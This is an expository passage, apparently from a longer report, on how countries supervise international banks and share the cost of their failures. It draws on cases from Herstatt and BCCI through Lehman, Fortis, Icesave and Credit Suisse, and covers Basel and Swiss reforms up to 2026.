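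Which authority supervises a bank's foreign office depends on the office's legal form. Beck (2016) gives the general rule in *Regulatory Cooperation on Cross-Border Banking*. The host authority supervises a subsidiary, which is a separate company in the host country, while the home authority supervises a branch, which is part of the parent bank. Neither arrangement puts the authority with the most at stake in charge of the whole group. Foreign banks' share of Mexican banking assets, for example, rose from 2% in 1997 to 83% in 2005. A subsidiary can dominate a small country's banking system and still be too small a part of the group to concern the home authority.

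### Three failures and three repairs

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. It was afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York, and banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day never received the dollars they were owed in return. The central banks of the leading industrial countries responded by setting up the Basel Committee, where their supervisors still meet.

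In 1975 the committee issued the Basel Concordat, under which every foreign banking office was to be adequately supervised. Broadly, home authorities would monitor the solvency of branches, and host authorities would monitor the solvency of subsidiaries. Host authorities would also take the lead in checking that local offices had enough cash to meet their payments.

Banco Ambrosiano, a Milan bank that collapsed in 1982, had run much of its foreign lending through a holding company in Luxembourg. Luxembourg did not supervise the company because it was not legally a bank, and the Italian authorities could see little of its business. The Italian authorities protected depositors in Milan but refused to cover the Luxembourg company's debts. The committee's 1983 revision of the Concordat therefore called for consolidated supervision, in which the home authority examines the whole group. A group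 can move money between its parts quickly, so one healthy office is poor evidence that the rest are sound. The revision also asked home and host authorities to judge the quality of each other's work.

The structure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) made consolidated supervision almost impossible. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, its managers worked in London, and it had offices in about 70 countries. Until 1987 different firms audited the two subsidiaries, so no auditor saw both sets of books.

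| Authority | Its part of BCCI | What it saw | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's monetary institute | The holding company and one main subsidiary, with nearly all their business abroad | That it could not supervise such a group alone | Withdraw the licence or make the group move its base |
| The Bank of England | The British branches, with the group's managers close by | From 1990, auditors' evidence of false transactions | Close the branches or lead the supervision of the group |
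| American authorities | A few offices | Money laundering, to which BCCI pleaded guilty in 1990, and later its secret control of a Washington bank | Prosecute and close the offices |

From the late 1980s several of BCCI's supervisors met as a college, a group that shares information about one bank, but the college had no power to give orders. In April 1990 BCCI's auditors, Price Waterhouse, reported that some of its transactions were false or deceitful. The Bank of England let the branches stay open and supported a plan for Abu Dhabi, the main shareholder, to put in money and reorganise the bank. There was a case for this, since a rich owner might save a bank that closure would destroy, but people went on depositing money for another year. After a further report in June 1991 described vast fraud, authorities in several countries closed BCCI's offices on 5 July.

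The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate. His report of October 1992 held BCCI's managers responsible for the fraud. It also found that the Bank of England had relied too much on Luxembourg, although British law gave the Bank duties of its own, and had not pursued warnings vigorously enough. Luxembourg officials had wanted Britain to take the lead, but the Bank had been reluctant. As in the third section's example of two agencies, either authority could have acted, but each preferred that the other did. Luxembourg could defend itself by pointing out that the business was elsewhere, and the Bank of England could point out that Luxembourg was the home authority.

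The courts did not settle the matter either. BCCI's liquidators sued the Bank of England in 1993, but the law protected supervisors from claims of ordinary negligence, so the liquidators had to prove bad faith. They abandoned the case in 2005.

The Basel Committee reacted to BCCI faster than the courts. Its minimum standards of 1992 required that:

- a home authority capable of consolidated supervision supervise every international bank;
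- both the home and the host authority consent before a bank opens a foreign office;
- the home authority have the right to collect information from foreign offices;
- a host authority that finds any of these conditions unmet be free to restrict the bank or keep it out.

The last of these was the most important change because it gave hosts a penalty they could impose without anyone else's permission. If a country supervises its banks badly, they may now lose access to foreign markets, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. But the threat is strongest before a bank opens, because once a foreign bank holds a large part of a country's deposits, expelling it could cause the crisis the host wants to prevent.

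Day-to-day cooperation still rests largely on supervisory colleges and on memoranda of understanding, which have no legal force. Beck observes that a memorandum loses its value as the bank's share price falls towards zero, because the interests of home and host supervisors diverge just when the information matters most. Memoranda are also better suited to sharing figures than suspicions, though an examiner's suspicion may be the earliest sign of trouble. Australia and New Zealand went further and wrote cooperation into law. Australian banks dominate New Zealand's financial system, and since 2006 New Zealand law has required its central bank to consult the Australian authorities and to try to avoid harming Australia's financial stability. Australia amended its own law similarly.

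### When fear of blame produces an agreement

The Concordat settled who should supervise a bank but not how safe the bank had to be. A bank's main safeguard is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but banks regard it as expensive. In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), the political scientist Ethan Kapstein described the dilemma of regulators who are expected to keep domestic banks both stable and competitive with foreign rivals. A strict capital rule helps keep banks stable but may make them less competitive.

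If every regulator reasons this way, capital requirements may end up too low everywhere. In a model that Beck summarises, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez reach this result by assuming that each regulator ignores the stability its own strictness brings to other countries. This is the kind of free riding described in the previous section. The model does not explain why regulators sometimes avoid free riding.

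In *Regulating Capital* (2007), David Singer uses blame to explain why regulators seek international standards. Regulators want to keep legislators from interfering in their work. Legislators interfere when voters are angry after a crisis or when banks complain that the rules are handicapping them. A regulator can usually find a requirement that provokes neither reaction. Singer argues that regulators seek an international standard when no such requirement is left.

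Suppose, hypothetically, that legislators will punish a regulator who lets banks hold less than 6% capital, and banks will revolt if they have to hold more than 2 percentage points above their foreign rivals. The rivals hold 5%, so the regulator can safely require anything from 6% to 7%. Then a crisis raises the legislators' minimum to 8%. The banks will still accept no more than 7%, so any requirement will bring the regulator blame. If the rivals had to hold at least 6%, the regulator could impose 8% without a revolt, which gives the regulator a strong personal reason to negotiate that minimum with other countries.

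In earlier sections, foreign involvement mostly weakened protection because it let officials blame someone else for negligence. Here, an agreement protects officials from being accused of doing too much, which makes the cautious choice safer for their careers.

The timing of the 1988 Basel Accord fits Singer's account well. When Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its debts, several of the largest American banks had lent more to Latin America than their entire capital. In 1983, while considering a request for more IMF funding, Congress passed a law directing regulators to set minimum capital levels and encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. American banks also complained that Japanese banks with much less capital were taking their business. The Bank of England had faced criticism after rescuing a failed bank, Johnson Matthey Bankers, in 1984. The American and British authorities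 announced a joint proposal in January 1987. In July 1988 the Basel Committee adopted a standard under which international banks would hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

Japan's regulators also agreed, though they were under no such pressure. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), attribute this to American power. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who resented the rescue of careless banks, without putting American banks at a disadvantage, so they pushed part of the cost onto foreign competitors. The joint proposal carried an implied threat that banks which fell short might lose access to New York and London. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital.

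The two accounts are mostly about different questions. Singer explains why Washington and London wanted a standard in the 1980s and not earlier, and Oatley and Nabors explain why Tokyo accepted it. They conflict over whether the accord was meant to make everybody safer or to take business from Japan. If it was meant to take business from Japan, it seems to have failed at first, because John Wagster found in a 1996 study that shareholders of Japanese banks gained from the events leading up to the accord.

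Singer also compares banking with the securities industry, where regulators tried to agree on capital standards and gave up in the early 1990s. The American securities regulator was not caught between two kinds of blame, and it opposed the proposal. This contrast supports Singer's explanation, but it supports the power account equally well, because the United States got what it wanted in both cases. Fear of blame probably produced the demand for the Basel Accord, but an accord would have been much less likely if the regulators who feared blame had worked in small countries.

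### How long supervisors let a weak bank run

Even with an agreed capital standard, a supervisor must still decide when to step in at a failing bank. Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, examined whether a bank's foreign business distorts that decision. Their model starts with a bank that has 90 of debt, mainly deposits, and 10 of shareholders' equity. If the supervisor steps in, the bank's assets are worth 100. If the supervisor waits, the assets are worth 108.5 if the bank succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it fails, its borrowers and the wider economy also lose another 50.

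If everyone affected lives in one country, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below about 5.4%. Shareholders receive most of the gains from waiting, while depositors and borrowers bear most of the losses. A supervisor who counts only domestic gains and losses will therefore judge waiting differently when some of these people live abroad.

| Type of bank | Chance of failure at which the supervisor steps in |
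|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of its deposits are foreign | 7.5% |
| Half of its assets are foreign | 6.4% |
| Half of its equity is foreign | 2.8% |

A national supervisor intervenes too late when a bank has many foreign depositors and borrowers, and too early when it has many foreign shareholders. If half of a bank's deposits, loans and equity were foreign, the supervisor would ignore half of the gains and half of the losses, and so would treat the bank like a domestic one. The danger comes from banks that are much more foreign in some of these respects than in others. The big Icelandic banks were an extreme example, with large foreign deposits and assets but almost entirely Icelandic owners. They also collected many deposits through foreign branches, which left host authorities with little information and even less power.

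To test the model, Beck and colleagues collected data on government interventions in 55 European and American banks across 15 countries between 2007 and 2009. They measured each bank's weakness by the price of insuring its debt against default three days before the intervention. A higher price means the supervisor had waited longer. The price averaged 417 basis points, or 4.17% of the insured debt a year, and ranged from 52 to 3,626 basis points.

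The price at intervention was between 0.78% and 1.3% higher for each additional percentage point of foreign deposits or assets, and between 0.84% and 0.98% lower for each additional point of foreign equity. Ten more points of foreign deposits would therefore correspond to an average price of roughly 450 to 475 basis points instead of 417. These estimates account for differences in the banks' size, capital and state ownership, and for whether the intervention came after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

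The evidence fits the model but is not very strong. Without those adjustments, the correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers compared different banks at a single moment, so the results do not show that a supervisor became more lenient as a bank expanded abroad. Foreign business is also not the only cause of delay. Washington Mutual, whose business was American, had one of the highest prices at intervention, as did the three large Icelandic banks.

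The study is also evidence against a simple version of the argument about diffuse responsibility, since having several domestic agencies supervise banks made no consistent difference to how late the intervention came. The supervisor in the model does not fear blame and serves the nation faithfully, neglecting only foreigners. The results therefore bear on the spillover gap from the first section, not on the accountability gap.

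### Two examiners for the same bank

In the United States, state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who apply the same rules. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this arrangement to test whether it matters who supervises a bank. This is usually hard to tell because banks can choose a charter partly to get the supervisor they prefer. But after a 1994 law, state and federal examiners took turns inspecting many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Banks could not choose which examiner came next, so the researchers could compare the two examiners' assessments of the same bank.

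Examiners rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. If state and federal examiners had applied the same standards, each would have made about half of all downgrades. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of them. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing federal downgrades. Changing from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the amount it usually varied over time. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

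State examiners were more lenient than federal ones, especially where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and trained staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. The international study found the same bias toward protecting the local economy. A state that closes a weak bank loses jobs and credit immediately, while much of the cost of waiting falls on a national deposit insurance fund.

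Leniency seems to have done harm. The more harshly federal examiners rated a bank compared with state examiners, the more likely the bank was to get into serious trouble later. A gap larger by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to have shown that leniency caused the trouble, and states with weak economies might have had both lenient examiners and failing banks.

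In the same study, banks whose supervisors switched from joint supervision to taking turns received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Taking turns saved money, but it removed the stricter examiner half of the time. Two supervisors were stricter together than when they alternated, which suggests that sharing a duty does less harm when each can see the other's work. It may also help that both had to reach a verdict, whereas each of BCCI's supervisors could wait for another to do so.

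A single supervisor for all the countries where a bank works would remove the bias towards any one of them. Beck and Wagner (2016), in *Supranational Supervision*, argue that this is most worthwhile where bank failures in one country do a lot of harm in others and the countries are alike. Where their laws and the costs of a failure differ, a common rule will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Some countries may also lose by joining even when the group gains, and could reasonably refuse. The euro area now has a common supervisor for its largest banks, but agreeing on who should pay for failures has been harder.

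### The Basel rules in 2026

The Basel Committee finished its latest set of capital rules, the last part of Basel III, in 2017. Almost nine years later, the largest Western financial centres apply them to very different degrees.

The European Union has applied most of the rules since January 2025. According to JD Supra's *Prudential Regulation in 2026*, the EU postponed the part on banks' trading first to 2026 and then to 2027. It will also limit how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own risk models, but this limit will not apply in full until 2032, instead of 2028. Britain published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, except for the part on internal models for trading, which is delayed until 2028, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*.

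US regulators have shifted from proposing higher bank capital requirements to proposing lower ones. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), a 2023 proposal would have raised affected banks' requirements by an estimated 16%, and a 2024 version would have raised those of the largest banks by 9%. Regulators replaced these plans in March 2026. They estimate that a companion rule for smaller banks would cut the core capital required of those with assets under $100 billion by 7.1%. The Federal Reserve has scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

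Britain and the EU have both openly cited other countries' choices. Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* reports that Britain put off its start by a year because of uncertainty about American plans. It also reports that in November 2025 the European Commission was consulting on up to three years of relief in areas where other jurisdictions had departed from the trading rules or indicated that they would. In a consultation paper quoted by IFR, the British regulator explained its further delay on internal models by pointing to "the costs and complexity of running different models across jurisdictions".

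American officials have mostly given domestic reasons. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* that the new proposals would remove overlapping requirements and match capital to actual risk. Foreign competition comes up in the American debate in complaints that the rules are too strict. At a congressional hearing reported by the ABA Banking Journal, Andy Barr, who chairs the House subcommittee on financial institutions, objected that American regulators had made banks hold more capital than other countries' standards require.

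Barr's complaint concerns one of the two pressures on regulators that Singer describes, the one that pushes capital requirements down. The other, fear of blame for a crisis, was stronger in 2023, when the 16% proposal came four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The order of the delays also resembles the explanation of the 1988 accord based on power, since Europe waits for the United States more than the reverse. A European regulator who cites American delay may sincerely want to spare banks the expense of two systems, or may welcome an excuse not to make them hold more capital. If the United States adopts its rules and the European postponements continue, the second explanation will become more plausible.

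## Who pays when an international bank fails

Better supervision and more capital make bank failures less likely, but some large banks will still fail, and governments must then decide who bears the losses. Thomas Huertas, an official at Britain's financial regulator, wrote in 2009 that financial institutions "may be global in life, but they are national in death". *Resolution of international banks* (Schoenmaker, 2017) applies the phrase to the 2007–2009 crisis. A healthy international bank moves cash and staff between countries as if it were one firm, but legally it is a collection of companies. When it fails, each company falls under the law of its own country. Any public money must come from a national treasury, whose minister answers to national taxpayers.

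### Three failures in 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, managed the cash of its companies around the world from New York. When the parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, its London company stopped receiving cash and collapsed the same day. The Federal Reserve lent only to the American part, which stayed open until Barclays, a British bank, bought most of its business a week later. Barclays had considered buying the whole firm, but the British authorities would not let it guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, later said that British taxpayers could not stand behind an American bank. His American counterpart, Henry Paulson, said on the day of the bankruptcy that he had never thought it right to risk taxpayers' money on Lehman. Within weeks, Paulson was saying instead that the government could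 not legally have lent to Lehman because it had too little collateral.

Bryan Marsal, who ran Lehman in bankruptcy, estimated that an orderly filing could have preserved up to $75 billion for its creditors. Only part of that sum depended on cooperation between countries, because an orderly filing would mainly have needed more time.

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, came closer to a joint rescue. On 28 September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put in €11.2 billion, each supporting the part of the bank on its own territory. Customers kept withdrawing money, and the agreement collapsed within a week. The Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and its finance minister, Wouter Bos, told the public that the state had secured the healthy part of the group. Belgium took over most of the rest and arranged to sell a majority to the French bank BNP Paribas, promising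 savers a strong new owner. Belgian shareholders sued because nobody had consulted them, and in December the Belgian government resigned over allegations that it had put pressure on the judges.

According to Schoenmaker's figures, state aid eventually reached €10.8 billion for the Belgian bank and €16.9 billion for ABN AMRO, which absorbed the Dutch businesses. The total is about two and a half times the €11.2 billion in the joint plan. This comparison overstates what cooperation would have saved, because the joint plan might not have been enough and the governments received valuable shares for their money.

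Iceland's three big banks had grown to about nine times the size of its economy before they collapsed in October 2008. One of them, Landsbanki, had collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches under the name Icesave, so Iceland's small deposit insurance fund was responsible for insuring those savings. The Icelandic government moved domestic deposits into new banks and left foreign deposits in the failed ones. Its prime minister, Geir Haarde, warned Icelanders that supporting the banks could bankrupt the nation. Britain froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law, and its prime minister, Gordon Brown, called Iceland's conduct illegal. The British and Dutch governments repaid their savers and demanded about €4 billion from Iceland. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in two referendums, and in 2013 a European court ruled in Iceland's favour.

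By early 2016 the sale of Landsbanki's remaining assets had covered the depositors' claims in full. The three governments had therefore spent years fighting over a loss that, apart from interest and legal costs, did not occur. Nobody could have known this in 2008, but an agreement to share whatever loss remained would have cost the governments little and prevented most of the dispute.

### A bargain that can fail although everyone would gain

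Suppose a rescue costs 10 and would be worth 6 to country A, 4 to country B and 3 to country C. Together they would gain 3, but none will pay 10 alone. A and B would only break even without C, and any other pair would lose, so each country can refuse to join unless it gets good terms.

Each country could pay in proportion to what it says the rescue is worth to it. If everyone is honest, C pays 2.3 and gains 0.7. If C claims the rescue is worth only 1, it pays 0.9 and gains 2.1.

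| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of the rescue | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Payment if all are honest | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Payment if C claims a value of 1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Payment under a fixed 50:30:20 rule | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

B has the same temptation. If B claims a value of 2 while C claims 1, the three claims add up to only 9, the rescue looks like a waste of money, and the bank fails. Finance ministers often have only a weekend to find out which claims are false.

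Burden sharing means agreeing beforehand how to divide the cost. Under the 50:30:20 rule in the table, each country gains 1, and no country can lower its bill by understating its interest. The rule also lets a minister defend the payment to voters by pointing to the law, instead of having to explain why taxpayers paid 5 when a tougher negotiator might have paid 4.

A rule can still fail if it makes a country owe more than the rescue is worth to it. If the countries had agreed on equal shares, each would owe 3.3, which is too much for C. C might have signed such a rule years earlier, before anyone knew which bank would fail, because if each country had been equally likely to be in the position of A, B or C, each would have expected a benefit of 4.3 for its 3.3. Once the bank fails, C would rather break its promise. Charles Goodhart and Schoenmaker proposed two kinds of rule in 2009. One divides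 the cost by the size of each economy or population. The other divides it by where the failing bank does business, which should match each country's interest more closely, so fewer countries would want to back out.

Schoenmaker thinks the rules for sharing the cost of a bank failure between governments have to be legally binding. A large bank failure is so rare and expensive that a government may care more about saving money now than about being trusted next time, so it has little reason to keep a voluntary promise. In 2008, governments did not follow their non-binding agreements.

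### The financial trilemma

Schoenmaker's financial trilemma is that a country can have any two of a stable financial system, international banks, and national control over supervision and rescues, but not all three.

- A large country can keep its global banks and its national control, because it can afford to rescue the banks. Other countries where those banks operate have no assurance that it will rescue the foreign parts too, as Lehman's London creditors discovered.
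- Countries can keep stability and global banks if they supervise the banks together and share the cost of failures.
- A country can keep stability and national control if it insists that foreign banks operate through local companies with their own capital. Banks then become less international in everything but name.

To see which countries could afford a rescue alone, Schoenmaker estimated what it would cost to restore the capital of each country's three largest banks. The estimates are based on a cost of 4.5% of the banks' assets, near the top of the likely range in past rescues. The average in Europe was 2.7%, and the last column of the table uses that figure instead.

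| Home of the three banks (2015) | Cost at 4.5% of assets, as a share of GDP | Cost at 2.7% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 13.5% | 8.1% |
| Netherlands | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| France | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Euro area as a whole | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| United States | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Schoenmaker puts the limit of what a country can credibly afford at about 8% of GDP, because Belgium managed roughly that much without outside help and Spain did not. All four individual European countries in the table exceed this limit on the cautious estimate, but only Switzerland does on the average estimate, and only slightly. The case against medium-sized countries therefore depends heavily on a pessimistic assumption and on a limit drawn from two countries. Pooling clearly helps on either estimate, but only if the other members pay.

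According to Schoenmaker, Britain and Switzerland, which had no partners to share costs with, pushed their banks to shrink after the crisis, while euro-area countries kept theirs. This fits the trilemma, but British and Swiss banks had also suffered heavy losses, which gave them their own reasons to shrink.

### One global resolution or several national ones

In a resolution, an authority takes control of a failing bank, imposes losses on shareholders and some creditors, and keeps essential services running. *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2018) compares two ways to resolve an international bank. In a single global resolution, investors in the parent company bear the losses, and money can move to whichever subsidiary needs it. In separate national resolutions, each country relies on capital held locally, and the bank usually breaks up.

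A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. A bank has an American and a British subsidiary. In a crisis, one of them will turn out to have a surplus of 20, and a joint plan would move 10 of it to the other. Each subsidiary can then count on 10 whatever happens, so each needs about 10 less loss-absorbing capital than it would on its own. The group also stays together, which preserves shared computer systems and cash management.

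Regulators who serve only their own country may never set up such a plan. Suppose it is worth 5 to each country in capital saved and disruption avoided, and the country where the surplus appears must pay the other 10. If the surplus is equally likely to appear in either country, expected payments cancel out and both join. If it has a 90% chance of appearing in America, the American regulator expects to lose 8 on average from the payments. America would be worse off by 3 overall, so it stays out, although Britain would gain 13. Britain could in principle pay America to join, but a British minister would have to defend that payment when no bank was in trouble.

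A plan that both countries joined can also break down in the crisis. The regulator whose subsidiary has the surplus can ring-fence the money, keeping it for local use. This saves 10 but splits the group. If the split would cost the local subsidiary 15 in value, handing over the money is cheaper. If it would cost only 5, the regulator keeps the 10, and the other subsidiary collapses or needs a bailout.

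Bolton and Oehmke therefore favour separate national resolutions for banks whose national parts run independently and might need large transfers. For other banks, they suggest placing some capital in each country in advance. In the example, an extra 6 in each subsidiary would reduce the transfer to 4. That is less than the 5 that would be lost in a split, so the regulator would cooperate. This is safer than relying on a promise the regulator will not keep, and it requires less capital than giving each subsidiary the full 10.

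As in the previous section's model of bank supervisors, the problem comes entirely from the spillover gap. Blame avoidance could widen that gap, because voters can easily see money sent abroad during a crisis.

### Three attempts at repair

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies. In 2011 it adopted the Key Attributes, a standard for handling failing banks, which G20 leaders endorsed. Under this standard, governments should be able to replace a bank's managers, transfer its business to a buyer, and carry out a bail-in, which cancels shares and turns debt into new shares. Each of the largest banks has a crisis management group in which authorities from its home country and other countries where it operates prepare a plan. In 2015 the FSB added a standard for how much debt these banks must issue that can be converted in a bail-in.

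Bail-in makes the bargaining problem much smaller. If investors absorb 8 of the 10 in the earlier example, the remaining 2 is less than the rescue is worth to any of the three countries, so one of them can pay it alone. However, Schoenmaker cites several economists and officials who warn that imposing losses on a large bank's creditors could spread panic to other banks. Even a recapitalised bank may need enormous loans to survive a run. The Key Attributes are not binding, and they largely leave each country to decide who provides those loans.

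Swedish banks dominate banking in the Baltic states, so the failure of a Swedish bank could do great damage in Estonia. In 2010 the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed an agreement to divide the cost of a rescue largely according to the bank's importance to each economy. They rehearsed a crisis together in 2019. But the agreement has no legal force, and no large bank failure has tested it. By Schoenmaker's reasoning, governments are most likely to break it when a rescue would cost them the most.

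The euro area has gone much further. In 2014 the European Central Bank became the supervisor of its largest banks, and a common board now decides how to resolve them. Banks paid for a joint resolution fund of about €80 billion, which began in 2016 as a set of national compartments that merged in stages until the end of 2023. When the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the board wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders overnight and sold it to a rival for €1, with no public money. This success is little evidence of how countries would share losses, because the bank was mostly Spanish and the fund paid nothing. Later that month Italy spent almost €5 billion of public money on two regional banks that the board had declined to resolve.

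Two parts of this banking union are missing. The European Commission proposed common deposit insurance in 2015, but German politicians objected that German savers would be insuring weak banks elsewhere, and governments have never adopted the plan. They did agree that the euro area's bailout fund would lend to the resolution fund if that fund ran out of money, but Italy's parliament refused to ratify the treaty change in December 2023.

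Colliander (2026), in *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, reports that the resolution fund still had no such reserve in October 2026. That month the FSB rated the banking union "materially non-compliant" on crisis funding, the second-lowest grade. Colliander points out that Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, is nine times the size of the fund, but a failed bank rarely loses more than a small part of its assets. Using Schoenmaker's cautious figure of 4.5% of assets, restoring Nordea's capital would take about 40% of the fund. The fund looks too small mainly for a crisis that hits several large banks, or for a run in which a single bank needs tens of billions in cash.

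### Credit Suisse, and a plan nobody used

Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list of the most important banks, was the first of them to come close to resolution under the new rules. After years of scandals and losses, clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in October 2022. A second run began in March 2023, after several American banks had failed. Credit Suisse still met the legal capital requirements, but it was running out of cash.

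The authorities had prepared well, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had worked with American and British authorities on a single global resolution since the previous year, and by Saturday 18 March they had near-final documents. Under the plan, a bail-in would have turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares, and the bank would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, around three times the normal level. The foreign authorities said they were ready to support it.

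On Sunday the Swiss government chose a takeover by UBS, the country's other big bank.

| | Planned resolution | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (16 billion) | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of other bail-in debt | Become the new owners | Keep their claims |
| Government guarantee against losses | None | Up to 9 billion, after UBS has lost 5 billion |
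| New central bank loans | Up to 100 billion, with a state guarantee | Up to 200 billion, half with a state guarantee |

Taxpayers lost nothing. Credit Suisse repaid the state-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August. But the Swiss government had taken a risk that the Key Attributes were supposed to remove. No other government shared the guarantee, although a collapse could also have done damage in London and New York.

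The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in would spread the crisis in such a nervous market, and doubted that customers would trust the recapitalised bank. According to BusinessLIVE (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want to experiment by making Switzerland the first country to close a global bank. Most of the foreign officials and private institutions that a Swiss expert group interviewed thought the danger of a global crisis was much smaller than the Swiss authorities did.

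This looks more like a problem of blame than of free riding. If the bail-in had gone wrong, Swiss officials would have been responsible for starting a financial crisis with an untried method. To avoid that risk, they accepted a guarantee that might never lose money and a larger UBS, whose dangers would appear years later. However, an official who did not care about blame could have made the same choice out of caution. Because Switzerland did not try the bail-in, nobody knows whether the foreign authorities would have kept their promises once their own citizens began to bear losses, so the case does not refute Bolton and Oehmke's warning about ring-fencing.

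Converting the debt into shares also posed a legal problem, because American investors held much of it and the conversion would have counted as a sale under American securities law. The sale would have needed either registration or an exemption, and the American securities regulator, the SEC, does not confirm exemptions in advance. FINMA had a solution that relied on advice from the bank's lawyers, but SEC staff still expected difficulties.

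The FSB concluded that the episode showed its framework was sound, since it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. The FSB designed the framework and had reason to defend it. If governments keep choosing other solutions, investors will have less reason to expect to bear the losses next time.

### What has changed since

Switzerland has concentrated on making its remaining big bank easier to save without public money. In April 2026 the government proposed that large banks finance their stakes in foreign subsidiaries entirely with shareholders' capital. At present about half can come from debt. If a stake of 100, backed by about 50 of capital, falls to 80, the Swiss parent still loses 20 of capital. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), this partial backing contributed significantly to Credit Suisse being unable to recover by itself. With full backing,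 a bank could sell foreign businesses at a loss without weakening the parent's capital ratio.

The government estimated that the rule would add about $20 billion to the parent bank's capital. FINMA (2026) supported it and described the decision as a choice between shareholders' interests and taxpayers' risks. The upper house rejected full capital backing for foreign subsidiaries by 23 votes to 22, then approved 90% (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). The lower house's economic committee also supported 90% on 24 November (*Lex UBS*, 2026), by a majority that Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) describes as narrow. The full lower house still has to vote, and opponents could then demand a referendum.

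UBS calls the proposal excessive and says it would make the bank less competitive. Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, lists shrinking the bank's international operations as one of UBS's options. Under the trilemma, a small country that wants both stability and national control has to accept that outcome. Some investors want UBS to move its headquarters abroad instead, which would shift the risk to another country's taxpayers.

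In August, the Swiss Federal Council opened a consultation on the rest of its reforms. Banks with at least 250 employees would have to record which senior manager is responsible for which decisions. FINMA could step in earlier and impose fines, large banks would need better resolution plans, and banks could borrow more easily from the central bank in a crisis. Managers would find it harder to shift blame to one another, but no foreign government would take on any of the cost of a failure.

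The FSB planned no major new standards for 2026 because it saw the remaining problems as ones of execution, according to its *2025 Resolution Report* (2026). To help carry out its existing rules, it set up a task force on cross-border bail-ins and reviewed how 19 jurisdictions would provide emergency funding. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). Part of the legal problem has also shrunk. RegAlert's *Bank of England enhances resolution readiness with updated operational guides* (2026) reports that the SEC has accepted that one instrument the Bank of England would use in a bail-in needs no additional American registration. This helps with British banks but does not solve the problem for every country.

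### Why the euro area went furthest

Joint arrangements for failing banks have gone furthest where countries had already pooled authority and could identify who would pay. Euro-area countries first shared a central bank, then a supervisor, and then a resolution fund. Shared supervision needed to come before the fund because a country has good reason to refuse to insure banks that another country supervises badly. The banks themselves were also an obvious source of money for the fund. Governments have made much less progress on the arrangements still missing, which might require one country's savers or taxpayers to pay for a bank failure in another.

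Shared authority may not fully explain why governments are willing to pay. Countries with a common currency suffer more from one another's bank failures, and the euro area agreed on common supervision only in 2012, when the debt crisis threatened the currency itself. That danger could have made governments willing both to share authority and to pay. The Nordic and Baltic countries, whose banks were also closely connected, agreed in writing on how to share costs, but the agreement was not binding and did not create a common authority.

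The FSB's grades also show that the pooling is incomplete. All four places that fully met its funding standard have a single government or monetary authority that can promise money in a crisis. The banking union has a common supervisor and a common fund, but when the fund runs out, the union's members still have to agree on who will provide the rest.

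## Why countries delay warning each other

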